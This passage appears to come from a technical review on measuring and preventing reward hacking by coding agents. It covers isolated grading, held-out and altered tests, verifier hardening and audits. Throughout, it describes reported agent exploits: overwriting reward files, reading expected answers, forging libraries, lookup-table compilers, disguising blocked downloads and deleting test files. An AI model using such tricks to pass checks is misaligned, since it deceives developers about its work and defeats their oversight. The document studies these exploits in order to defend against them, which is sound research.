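All these training runs rewarded passing the tests, so they measure h where the incentive to hack is strongest. h may be much smaller in a study that trains a policy on a learned reward model. Researchers therefore cannot correct other results by subtracting the 79 points from the LeetCode experiment. The environments also made hacking unusually easy. Wu and Tang call theirs a controlled stress test and note that restricting access to the tests would be simpler than their own technique for discouraging hacks.

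The experiments also provide no value for P, because nobody tested which of the hacked programs a learned reward model would accept. Its value could change even the sign of the reported gap. Suppose a reward model had detected the replaced tests in the LeetCode answers and accepted only 20% of all answers. With a recorded pass rate of 93% and a true rate of 14%, the reported gap would be −73 points and the real gap 6 points, so the reward model would seem far too strict when it was actually slightly too lenient.

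## Isolating the grader from the policy's code

In the training experiments, policies could hack the verifier because their code ran in the same place as the tests. Isolated grading puts the tests, the expected answers and the recorded result where the policy's code can't access them. This removes most tampering from G. Researchers can also grade the same submissions with and without isolation to estimate how much tampering there was.

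### A sandbox that doesn't protect the grader

Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops them from damaging anything outside it. If the tests run in the same sandbox, it doesn't protect the tests from the agent. So even if a study correctly reports that it sandboxed its agents, they may still be able to game its gold score.

When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, they blocked all network access except to the model itself, so agents could no longer download missing software libraries. Some agents forged the libraries or their identifying records outside the code they submitted. These runs passed when tested in the agent's sandbox but failed in a clean one.

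A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that known attacks on graders mostly use access that the benchmark itself grants. A virtual machine would enforce the same permissions more reliably, so the attacks would still work. But isolated grading also needs a sound sandbox, because an agent that breaks out of its own environment may reach the grader's.

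### The procedure, step by step

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a thorough design. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, and in each one an agent develops a single codebase through 5 to 15 steps. A separate verifier grades each step in its own container, a self-contained software environment, using a copy of the agent's files. During development, the team attacked its own verifiers and added a check whenever an attack worked. Together with precautions from other benchmarks, the design gives a procedure with seven steps:

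1. Export only the changes to the source code. This leaves behind replaced system programs and forged libraries. Dan and colleagues export a patch, while *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal mathematics, copies only one file and one folder. A patch can still contain a configuration file that falsifies the test report. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service for training coding agents, excludes test-configuration files because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests.
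2. Start a clean environment. Processes that the agent left running can't interfere with grading there. Houlamy and colleagues start a new environment for each test or group of tests, because in one task the first half of a submission could replace the second half before the grader reached it.
3. Restore the original tests. This undoes any edits or deletions. It can also rescue honest work: under the old SWE-Bench Pro verifier, 44 runs failed because the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change.
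4. Rebuild the program from its source. An agent then can't submit a compiled program that differs from its code. One attack on Multi-step SWE got around this by hiding the official program in a compressed file and unpacking it during the build, so the verifiers now search compressed files too.
5. Run the submission under an account that can't write the result or read the expected answers. Before Zeng, Liu and Lin had fully enforced this, a background process could overwrite the recorded reward with a 1. Another attack read the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases.
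6. Compare the outputs in a separate process. The submission can then neither redefine equality nor rewrite the report, because its code doesn't run where the comparison happens.
7. Require the expected number of tests to have run, and don't trust the exit code. A submission that quits early with a success code then fails. Multi-step SWE gives no reward if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, if the build fails or if grading takes too long.

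Omitting one isolation step can make the others ineffective. The standard grader for SWE-bench applies each patch in a fresh container, which keeps out altered system tools. But it reads the verdict from a log that the patch's code can influence, so that code can still falsify the result.

### Partial isolation in training

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes isolated grading in large-scale reinforcement learning. For software tasks, the company graded each submitted patch in a separate environment and removed later commits that might reveal the solution. A language model then checked the passing submissions, and any it classified as successful hacks got no reward.

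For its synthetic command-line tasks, Reflection AI at first ran the verifier in the agent's own environment. It separated the two after finding that this setup was generally not robust to reward hacking.

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) uses a more limited safeguard. Language models invent the projects and write the tests, and another agent writes the code. Before grading, the original tests replace those in the repository, so the agent gains nothing by editing them. But restoring the tests would not by itself protect against an altered test runner.

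The agent is also allowed to read the tests, because they are so strict that it would otherwise rarely pass, so it can copy the expected answers into its program. If such programs enter the training data, they look like successful solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues' experiment showed that a few of them can be enough to teach a policy to hack.

### Testing a grader before using it

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

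Fixing the flaws one at a time often failed. After a coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original attacks almost always stopped working, but BenchJack found new attacks. Only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that remained hackable tended to run the agent and the grader in the same environment, and small patches can't separate them. On four benchmarks with better designs, three rounds of attack and repair brought the hackable share below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

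BenchJack could read the benchmarks' code, but the attackers in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) were not shown the verifiers. (This is a different Zeng from the one behind Multi-step SWE.) Zeng and colleagues told three language models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks, and the models succeeded on 409, or 22%. As with Rajan's attacks, neither audit's figure is an estimate of h.

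Developers can look for such flaws before training starts, for example by fuzzing the verifier, which means giving it large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), these inputs are mostly wrong answers. Ray gave the same answers to a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one. Any answer that only the faulty one accepted pointed to a bug.

For code, the faulty verifier accepted 55.7% of wrong programs on average, and the strict one accepted none. In a version of the test that added one check at a time, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests. The programs were toy examples with known faults, so this shows only that the strict verifier catches mistakes Ray had anticipated.

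Zeng and colleagues searched for flaws that nobody had anticipated. They first automatically moved each verifier into a separate environment. Then, for up to 15 rounds, one model tried to hack the verifier with access to the verifier's code, and another repaired whatever the first had exploited. They call this "weak-to-strong" hardening because the models that hacked and repaired the verifiers were weaker than those that later tested the result. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, performed on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

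| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original verifier | After separation | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the verifier's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most attacks based on published exploits, but it did little to stop an attacker that could read the verifier. In one task, the separated verifier still imported the agent's entire working folder, including test files. The first repair made the verifier import only the file the task asked the agent to change. Later attacks disabled the function that compared results, skipped tests or quit early, and each led to another repair. After the last repair, all three of Opus 5's attacks on that task failed.

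Even after hardening, 63.1% of the attacks with the code in view succeeded. Houlamy and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to the verdict still coming from the environment where the agent's code ran.

### When the submission and the tests share a process

An ordinary unit test loads the submission and calls its functions, so the submission runs in the same process as the code that checks it. The submission can therefore change the comparison or search the process's memory for the expected answer, as o3 did in METR's test. File permissions don't help, because the process must hold the answer to check the submission.

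Complete programs avoid this problem because a verifier can run them from the command line and read their output. Multi-step SWE tests submissions through such external interfaces. Software libraries are harder to grade because another program has to load them.

Houlamy and colleagues solve this by splitting each test in two. One of their tasks asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that it can take every second character of a text. The original test runs this operation on "abcdef" and checks that the result is "ace". In the split version, a program called an adapter loads the submission, runs the operation and sends back the result. A trusted program outside the adapter's environment holds the expected "ace" and makes the comparison. If the submission takes over the adapter and reports that all tests passed, the report has no effect, because the trusted program accepts only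 values.

The team used AI agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in two benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. It then had Claude Opus 5.5 attack the converted tasks. In the hardest version, the attacker could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. The split graders rejected 126 of the 168 attacks it completed. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests, five relied on answers that were already public, and one exploited an error in the conversion.

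In the other three, the submission took over the adapter and returned the right outcomes without implementing the feature. Some expected outcomes were easy to predict, such as an error in response to invalid input. Hiding an answer therefore gives little protection when there are only a few plausible answers.

Some tests can't be split this way. The team left 22 tasks unconverted, including several that require a running service or set a speed target. Most of the converted software tasks also keep the original test runner for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A submission can forge those results. Forging them isn't enough to pass, but an agent that adds the new feature and breaks an old one could hide the regression failure.

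### Errors that isolation leaves in the gold score

Isolated grading can ensure that a submission is graded with the original tests, but it doesn't improve them. A program that special-cases the test inputs still passes if the inputs and answers are available to the policy, and a weak test accepts the same wrong program in any environment. Across all their attacks, Houlamy and colleagues found 34 converted tasks whose tests accepted unsolved work. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the output file, so the attacker passed by writing a file containing every number below ten million.

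Isolating the grader in a clean container also doesn't catch retrieved answers, because they are part of the submitted source code. Before Dan and colleagues blocked the network, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks once it couldn't reach the site. Blocking the network still doesn't stop a model from remembering a fix that it saw in training.

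The patch itself can also contain a forgery, such as an imitation of a missing library. Dan and colleagues check patches separately for signs of this.

### What isolation costs

Strict graders reject some honest work, which raises f. Zeng and colleagues guarded against this by reviewing every repair, rerunning known good solutions against it and having a model solve the task afresh. In one task, all 11 known solutions still passed after the repair, and only the fresh attempt revealed that the repair blocked a file that a new, legitimate solution needed.

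When the team repeated the hardening without these checks, the final success rate of attacks made with the verifier's code in view was 57.5%, slightly lower than the 63.1% with the checks. But honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% with the checks. A researcher using the unchecked graders would see G fall by about 20 points on honest work and could blame the reward model for the wider gap.

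Isolation can also discard things that an honest solution needs, such as software installed outside the exported folders. Houlamy and colleagues' graders wrongly rejected seven submissions because they contained links to other files. But the overall effect on passes was small. Over two runs of the converted tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 241 times with the original graders and 243 times with the split ones, while GPT 6.1 Sol passed 284 times with the original graders and 274 times with the split ones. Each figure comes from fresh attempts, so some of the difference is chance.

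A policy may continue to attack the grader even when attacks no longer earn reward. If another answer in its GRPO group passes, training makes the failed attack less likely. But if every answer fails, the group provides no training signal, so the behavior can persist on hard tasks. Under Dan and colleagues' protocol, Gemini disguised a forbidden download request as traffic to the model, and the network controls blocked it. The Qwen Team also recorded tampering after removing known leaks from its environments.

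Failed attacks can also lower T, because an agent that spends its time attacking the grader may fail a task it could have solved. These attacks are easy to miss because the gold score records them as ordinary failures. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, therefore keeps a separate record of warning signs for each attempt, such as altered system packages or a reward file that existed before grading.

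### Grading the same submissions twice

Researchers can estimate tampering directly by giving the same submissions to an open grader and an isolated one that run the same tests. Let h_t be the share of submissions that are wrong and pass only because of tampering. Let h_w be the share that are wrong but pass both graders, through weak tests or special-casing. If both graders reject the same share f of correct programs, then

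G_open = T + h_t + h_w − f

G_isolated = T + h_w − f

and subtracting the second from the first gives

h_t = G_open − G_isolated.

The unknown quantities T, h_w and f cancel, so researchers don't have to establish which programs are correct. Suppose a reward model accepts 80% of submissions, the open grader passes 70% and the isolated one passes 55%. Tampering accounts for the 15-point difference between the graders, and switching to the isolated grader raises the reported gap from 10 points to 25. If 4% of submissions are wrong but pass both graders, and f is zero, the true gap is 29 points.

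The two graders must run the same tests, or the difference between their results will include passes due to weak tests, as it did in EleutherAI's testbed. Researchers also need to regrade the same files, since an agent that repeats a task may write a different solution. They should also inspect the cases where the graders disagree, because an isolated grader that wrongly rejects honest work inflates the estimate.

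Houlamy and colleagues made this comparison on 1,374 ordinary attempts by the Sonnet and GPT models, and the original and split graders agreed on 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the tests had crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In 12, the agent had changed test files to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. The remaining submission behaved differently from run to run. Even if all 12 had been undeserved passes, tampering that this comparison detects would have added less than one point to G. In the LeetCode experiment, where training had rewarded replacing the tests, the same subtraction gives about 79 points.

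The researchers also told Claude Opus 5.5 to attack the original graders. The model's safeguards stopped most attempts, but 71 passed without solving the task. The split graders rejected 55 of those, about three quarters of this small sample. The other 16 passed both graders because the tests were weak or the answers were public.

In a training study, researchers could save submissions from several checkpoints, including the untrained policy, and grade each set with both the open and the isolated grader. If G_open − G_isolated grows while the share of correct programs that each grader rejects stays constant, the policy is gaining more from tampering as training continues.

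## Held-out tests and altered tests

Held-out tests can catch special-casing, which isolated grading misses. They check the same requirement as the visible tests, but the policy never sees them and they never contribute to its reward. A program should pass them if it solves the general problem, but not if it only stores the visible answers. For example, the function that returns True only for 73 fails a held-out test on the number 1.

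### When a gap indicates special-casing

Researchers usually subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one. The difference measures special-casing only under four conditions:

- The held-out tests stayed hidden. An agent that can download or guess them can store those answers too.
- They cover the requirement and nothing beyond it. A missing case lets a shortcut through, and an extra demand fails honest programs.
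- They ran in isolated grading. A submission that forces a success code passes hidden tests as easily as visible ones, so the gap stays at zero however common the hack is.
- Honest programs that pass the visible tests rarely fail the held-out ones, or researchers have measured how often they do.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Let s be the share of submissions that pass the visible tests by special-casing, and e the share that pass them despite an honest error. Suppose the held-out tests catch a fraction a of the special-cased programs and a fraction b of the honest errors, and reject no correct programs. The share that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones is then

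as + be.

If 5% of programs pass the original tests by hacking and 10% pass despite honest mistakes, held-out tests that reject 90% of the hacks and 50% of the honest mistakes produce a gap of 9.5 points between the two pass rates. Honest mistakes account for more than half of that gap. In Zhang's MBPP runs, extra tests rejected 8.8% of the programs, although a search found no deliberate hacking.

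Researchers can correct G without knowing why a program failed. If a study records a pass only when a program passes both sets of tests, it removes all 9.5 points from h, lowering it from 15% to 5.5%. Researchers do need to know the cause of the failures if they want to find out whether optimization taught the policy to hack.

Khalifa and colleagues therefore counted a HumanEval program as cheating only if a language model classified it that way; passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones was not enough. They divided this count by the number of programs that passed the visible tests. If they had divided by all attempts, a model too weak to pass any visible test would have had a cheating rate of zero and looked honest.

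### Held-out tests from the same pool

*EvilGenie*, in its May 2026 version, compares held-out tests with two other ways of detecting hacks. The benchmark uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest tasks. For each problem, the researchers remove a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent then gets a folder containing the problem description, a solution template, a file of the remaining test cases and the script that runs them. It has ten minutes and can edit everything in the folder.

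After the agent submits its program, the researchers run the held-out tests, check whether the agent changed or deleted the testing files, and have five language models judge the program. A person reviews any submission that one of these methods flags.

The main comparison covered three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 462 runs, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Reviewers classified seven of them as hacks, three as heuristics and four as honest attempts. The four honest attempts each failed only one held-out test. Three were too slow for a large input, and the fourth missed an edge case.

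Some wrong programs also passed the held-out tests. Claude Code wrote heuristics for about a fifth of the problems, and three of them passed because the tests were poorly distributed. One heuristic used brute force for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. If a guess like this is right for the whole pool of tests, a random split can't expose it. Ten tests are also too few to catch rare errors reliably. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests.

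The check for edited files flagged six of Gemini's runs, all with correct solutions. In five, Gemini had deleted the testing files after passing, and in the sixth it had edited the testing script.

Agents hacked far more often on nine "ambiguous" problems, where the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the description. One such problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for the input 1 the test accepts only (20250126, 1), although a vast number of pairs qualify. On the ambiguous problems, Codex hacked in four of nine runs, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. On the other 145, the rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and 0.7%. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that over-strict tests can raise h as well as f, by encouraging the policy to hard-code answers. A hard-coded answer can also be legitimate, since a program that stores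 this pair for the input 1 and properly solves every other case would be correct.

The researchers concluded that language model judges detect hacks well and that held-out tests add little. They then tested more models with GPT-5 as the only judge and without the held-out tests. But the comparison of judges rests on only 12 positive cases. GPT-5 missed two of them, or 16.7%, which is compatible with a true miss rate from 2% to 48%. Reviewers also examined mainly flagged submissions and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every method missed would probably not appear in these figures. Held-out tests also usually cost less than a judge, and text planted in a submission can't influence them.

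### Held-out tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) pairs visible tests that each check one feature with hidden tests that combine several. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. In a database task, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so Zhao and colleagues argue that a genuine solution would pass both sets. They call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

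Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. In the abstract, the increase is 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the same version, it is 27 points, measured at the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. Neither figure is the growth of the average gap. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

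The paper's appendix reprints an earlier version of the work, which used different tasks and a different measure, so its results can't be combined with those from the 30 tasks. In that version, 73.8% of attempts to speed up routines for graphics processors counted as reward hacking because the routine ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. An honest improvement can have the same result if the routine takes up little of the total training time, so the 73.8% isn't a rate of deliberate cheating.

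At least one of the largest gaps in the newer experiments did come from hacking. Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

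But such exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code that couldn't work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this isn't deliberate hacking, although it still counts toward the gap they measure.

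They also added combinations of features to the visible tests. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could handle combinations once the visible tests covered them. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, probably because the combinations were hard to implement. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits the difficulty explanation, though weaker models also have more to gain from cheating.

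Another C compiler shows that a gap can arise without exposure to the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision for a separate project, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The tests used to develop the compiler included no invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues treat the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking, but it fits the definition of a weak-test pass better.

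### Estimating the gap without hacking

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, measured the gap between scores on provided and hidden cases, and looked for hacking separately. They gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, with eight attempts at each. An isolated grader scored the submissions on hidden cases and, for 21 of the tasks, also on the cases provided to the agents. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases. Language models then read every attempt and people checked their findings, but only 38 of 2,912 attempts (1.3%) contained an attempted exploit. Even if all 38 were on those 21 tasks and each produced a gap of 100 points, they would account for less than two of the 18 points.

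The gap averaged 10.6 points when the hidden and provided cases came from the same distribution, and 23.8 points when the hidden cases differed by design. On one task, models had to recognize faults in a type of machine that was missing from the provided data. Every submission scored perfectly on the provided cases, and the average gap was 67 points.

Cole and colleagues warn that a raw gap between visible and hidden scores isn't evidence of overfitting, and suggest comparing it with the gap of a reference solution on the same cases. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than that of the best-known designs on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases, but a simple subtraction would have attributed all of it to the agents.

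Comparing models on the same cases can also help. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, about twice the median of the others. On two tasks that involved reconstructing machine parts, it ranked first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. It also had the highest rate of attempted exploits, at 5.3%, but that is too low to explain most of its gap. Argon therefore seems mainly to have overfitted to the provided cases.

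In a training study, the natural reference is again the policy before optimization. The gap can grow simply because more programs pass the visible tests, so researchers should also check whether a larger share of those programs fails the held-out tests.

### Renaming a task without changing its logic

A held-out test can be harder than a visible one, so a model may fail it without having exploited the visible test. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, avoid this problem with isomorphic perturbation testing. They change the names in a task but keep its logical structure, then test the model's original answer on the renamed version.

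Their tasks ask for a rule that explains which trains travel east. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model might answer that a train goes east if it has a red car, or it might just list train0 as going east and train1 as going west. Both answers give the right directions, so a verifier that checks only the directions accepts both. The researchers then rename the trains t1 and t2 and keep the colors the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 and train1 no longer exist.

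The method also catches lists that look like general rules. GPT-5 once answered that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, which the answer identified by name. That answer fails once the cars are renamed. The method needs only the final answer, so it works on models whose reasoning isn't public.

On 1,000 tasks per model, GPT-5 used four shortcuts and the smaller GPT-5-nano used 368. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that hadn't been trained by reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers. This comparison doesn't establish that the training causes shortcuts, because the models differ in other ways and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the open models trained this way also used no shortcuts.

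A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only whether the verifier that set the reward used the original tasks or the renamed ones. In the run that used the original tasks, scores on both versions rose together until about step 250. Scores on the original tasks then kept rising while scores on the renamed tasks leveled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one kind of logic puzzle and one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to programming.

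Renaming largely removes the problem of honest errors, because a general rule gets the same result on both versions whether it is right or wrong. For the same reason, it can't detect a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples. In the two-train example, "a train goes east unless it has a blue car" passes both versions. If the true rule is about red cars, only a new example, such as a train with just a green car, would reveal the mistake. A gap near zero therefore shows that answers don't depend on the names, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

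Ordinary programs rarely depend on names in this way, but researchers can change their inputs in other ways that have a known effect on the output. If a program adds up a list, increasing one number by 1 should increase the total by 1. If it sorts a list, shuffling the list first should make no difference. Programmers call these metamorphic tests, and they are useful when nobody has a trusted solution, because they compare two outputs of the same program. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes a way to build agents from written specifications, includes such tests in its hidden set. When code seems to treat one input as a special case, Yao and colleagues recommend changing that input slightly and running the code again. For example, a program that stores the total 10 for the list 2, 3, 5 will probably fail on 2, 3, 6.

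### New inputs compared with changed answers

Researchers can also keep a test's input and change the expected answer to a wrong one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this to tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In one task, a function must count the whole numbers in a range that meet two conditions. For the range from 10 to 20, the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3, so no correct program can pass. The instructions told agents to follow the task description, not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the description.

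When the researchers changed one expected answer in each task's tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. In another version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. A program that stores one answer for each input can't pass both, so the agent needs another trick, such as editing the tests or counting calls to the function and returning a different answer each time. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in this version.

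The method works only if the altered task is impossible. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests, and the researchers then ran the known correct patch and an empty patch against them. On SWE-bench, one or the other passed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, so the researchers removed these tasks. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

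Researchers can take programs that a policy has already written and run them on new inputs, which helps correct G for that batch. ImpossibleBench instead changes the answers that tests expect and has agents make fresh attempts with the altered tests visible. This measures how readily agents cheat, but not how large h is on ordinary tasks.

How often a model cheats also depends on the kind of impossible task. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems in EvilGenie, but it almost never cheated on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks when it had a similar set of tools. EvilGenie suggests that models may be more willing to hard-code an alternative correct answer than a wrong one.

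Changed answers could also help researchers identify how an existing program passed. The table shows the expected results of regrading the program without letting the agent revise it.

| Program | New input, right answer | Old input, changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| General solution | Passes | Fails |
| Stores the visible answers | Usually fails | Fails |
| Reads the expected answer while running | Passes if it can find the new answer | Passes |
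| Forces the grader to report success | Passes unless grading is isolated | Passes unless grading is isolated |

The table is deduced from how these programs work, and Zhong and colleagues didn't use their altered tests in this way. If the deduction is right, new inputs are better for finding stored answers. Changed answers would be better for finding programs that read the answer or control the grader, because those programs would pass a test that no correct program can.

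When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and prevented edits, though agents could still special-case inputs. Holding out only some of the tests is a compromise that gives researchers an independent check while leaving the agent the information it needs to work.

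### How held-out tests lose their value

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on held-out tests can inflate that score, even if the policy never trains on those tests. Suppose a training run saves ten checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and researchers measure each one on 200 independent held-out tests. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent across checkpoints, the highest of the ten results will be about 5.4 points too high on average. Researchers who choose that checkpoint and report the same result will overstate G and understate the exploitation gap. Choosing this way also favors checkpoints with hacks that happen to pass those tests.

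Cole and colleagues found signs of this effect on the concrete-building task. From each group of eight attempts, they selected one by its score on the hidden buildings and one by its score on the provided buildings. On 16 new buildings, the attempts selected by provided score averaged 0.030 higher than those selected by hidden score. Selecting by hidden score had partly rewarded luck. A study therefore needs one set of tests for choosing checkpoints and another only for the final result.

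A policy can also find out what the hidden tests contain. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, includes a category of reward hacking for agents that obtain hidden tests from a later commit or over the network. If a program generates the hidden tests, an agent that has the program and its random seed can reproduce them. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to recover hidden cases by guessing the seeds, but it didn't succeed.

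A policy can sometimes guess what the held-out tests check. *The Verification Horizon* lists agents that reason about hidden tests when choosing their final patch. Over a long training run, a policy might also learn what tests usually look like, such as that large inputs often have the answer 0. Held-out tests with the same pattern would not reveal that shortcut, even if the policy had never seen them. No experiment described so far measures how quickly a held-out set becomes less useful in this way.

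A held-out test stops being independent once it is used as a reward. When Helff and colleagues rewarded success on renamed tasks, they removed the incentive to list trains by name. But the renamed tasks were no longer an independent check on that policy, because a wrong rule that passed them would earn the full reward. For evaluation, *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition* generates new tests for each trial and keeps the hidden ones fixed until the trial ends. In practical use, it moves any hidden test that the agent fails into the visible set so that the agent can be improved. This shrinks the hidden set, and a later measurement needs new tests to replace the ones moved.

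## Audits and trajectory review

However many submissions and test results researchers collect, they can't work out from these alone how many passes are undeserved. Moya and colleagues proved this by comparing training runs that differ only in which accepted answers are correct. The runs produce identical records, so the records can't be used to tell them apart. Researchers need other information, which audits and trajectory review can provide. In an audit, they check a sample of submissions by a slower, more reliable method, such as having an expert read the code. In trajectory review, they examine how the agent worked, including the commands it ran and the files it opened.

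### Why test results aren't enough

Suppose a task has two possible answers, A and B, and the verifier accepts both. The policy starts out giving each answer half the time. Both answers may be correct, or only A, or only B. If the random choices are the same, the policy gives the same first answer in all three cases, receives the same pass, and gets the same update, and each later step also matches until training ends. The training record therefore doesn't depend on which answers are correct, even if it includes every parameter of the policy.

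Moya and colleagues prove three limits, which the example illustrates:

- Detection means noticing that there are hacks at all. An alarm should stay silent if both answers are correct and go off if B is a hack. It has the same record to work with in both cases, so it goes off equally often.
- Identification means working out which passes are hacks. Even if researchers know that one of the two answers is a hack, a guess that is right when only A is correct is wrong when only B is.
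- Selective control means making hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. If B is the hack, the policy should give B less often, and if A is the hack, it should give A less often. A training method that uses only the record makes the same change in both cases, so it fails in at least one.

Developers often penalize a policy for moving far from its starting point, but this doesn't avoid the third limit. If the policy now gives A 70% of the time, the penalty pulls it back toward its original 50%, which helps if A is the hack but does harm if A is correct.

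The proofs assume that the verifier, the tasks and the training procedure stay fixed, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it also rejects some correct answers, the limits still hold, because the record then leaves even more possibilities open.

They also treat every accepted answer as possibly correct and possibly wrong, whatever it contains. Researchers usually know more than that. If B replaces the tests with a print statement, a programmer who reads B can see that it doesn't solve the task. The record included the text of B, but not the knowledge of what the task requires and what a hack looks like. A monitor with that knowledge can succeed. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds without it.

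The argument extends to a reward model trained only on test results, although Moya and colleagues don't discuss that case. The model's training labels would be the same whichever answers were correct, so its scores would be the same too. Comparing its scores with the test results therefore can't show which passes are undeserved. A reward model trained on people's judgments of correctness contains extra information, but researchers testing that model can't assume it is right.

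### What a random audit measures

Suppose researchers draw 200 passes at random, check each one thoroughly and find 50 hacks. The estimated share of passes that are hacks, q, is 50/200, or 0.25. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/200), or 0.06, so the true share is probably between 0.19 and 0.31.

This is enough to correct a reported gap. If 60% of submissions pass and none pass because of weak tests, h is 0.25 × 60, or 15 points, with a margin of 3.6 points. If the reward model accepts 70% of submissions, the reported gap is 10 points and the corrected gap is about 25.

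That correction assumes that no correct programs fail. To check this, researchers also have to audit some of the failed programs. If ten of 200 randomly chosen failed programs are correct, f is 5% of the 40% that failed, or 2 points, and the corrected gap falls to 23 points.

Measuring growth in the hacked share takes more audits. With 200 audits at each of two checkpoints and a hacked share near 0.25, the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 600 audits per checkpoint. Small samples can also miss rare hacks. If 1% of passes are hacks, 200 random audits have a 13% chance of finding none. These figures treat each pass as independent, but a policy often repeats a mistake on the same task, so 200 passes from 20 tasks give a much less certain estimate than 200 passes from 200 tasks.

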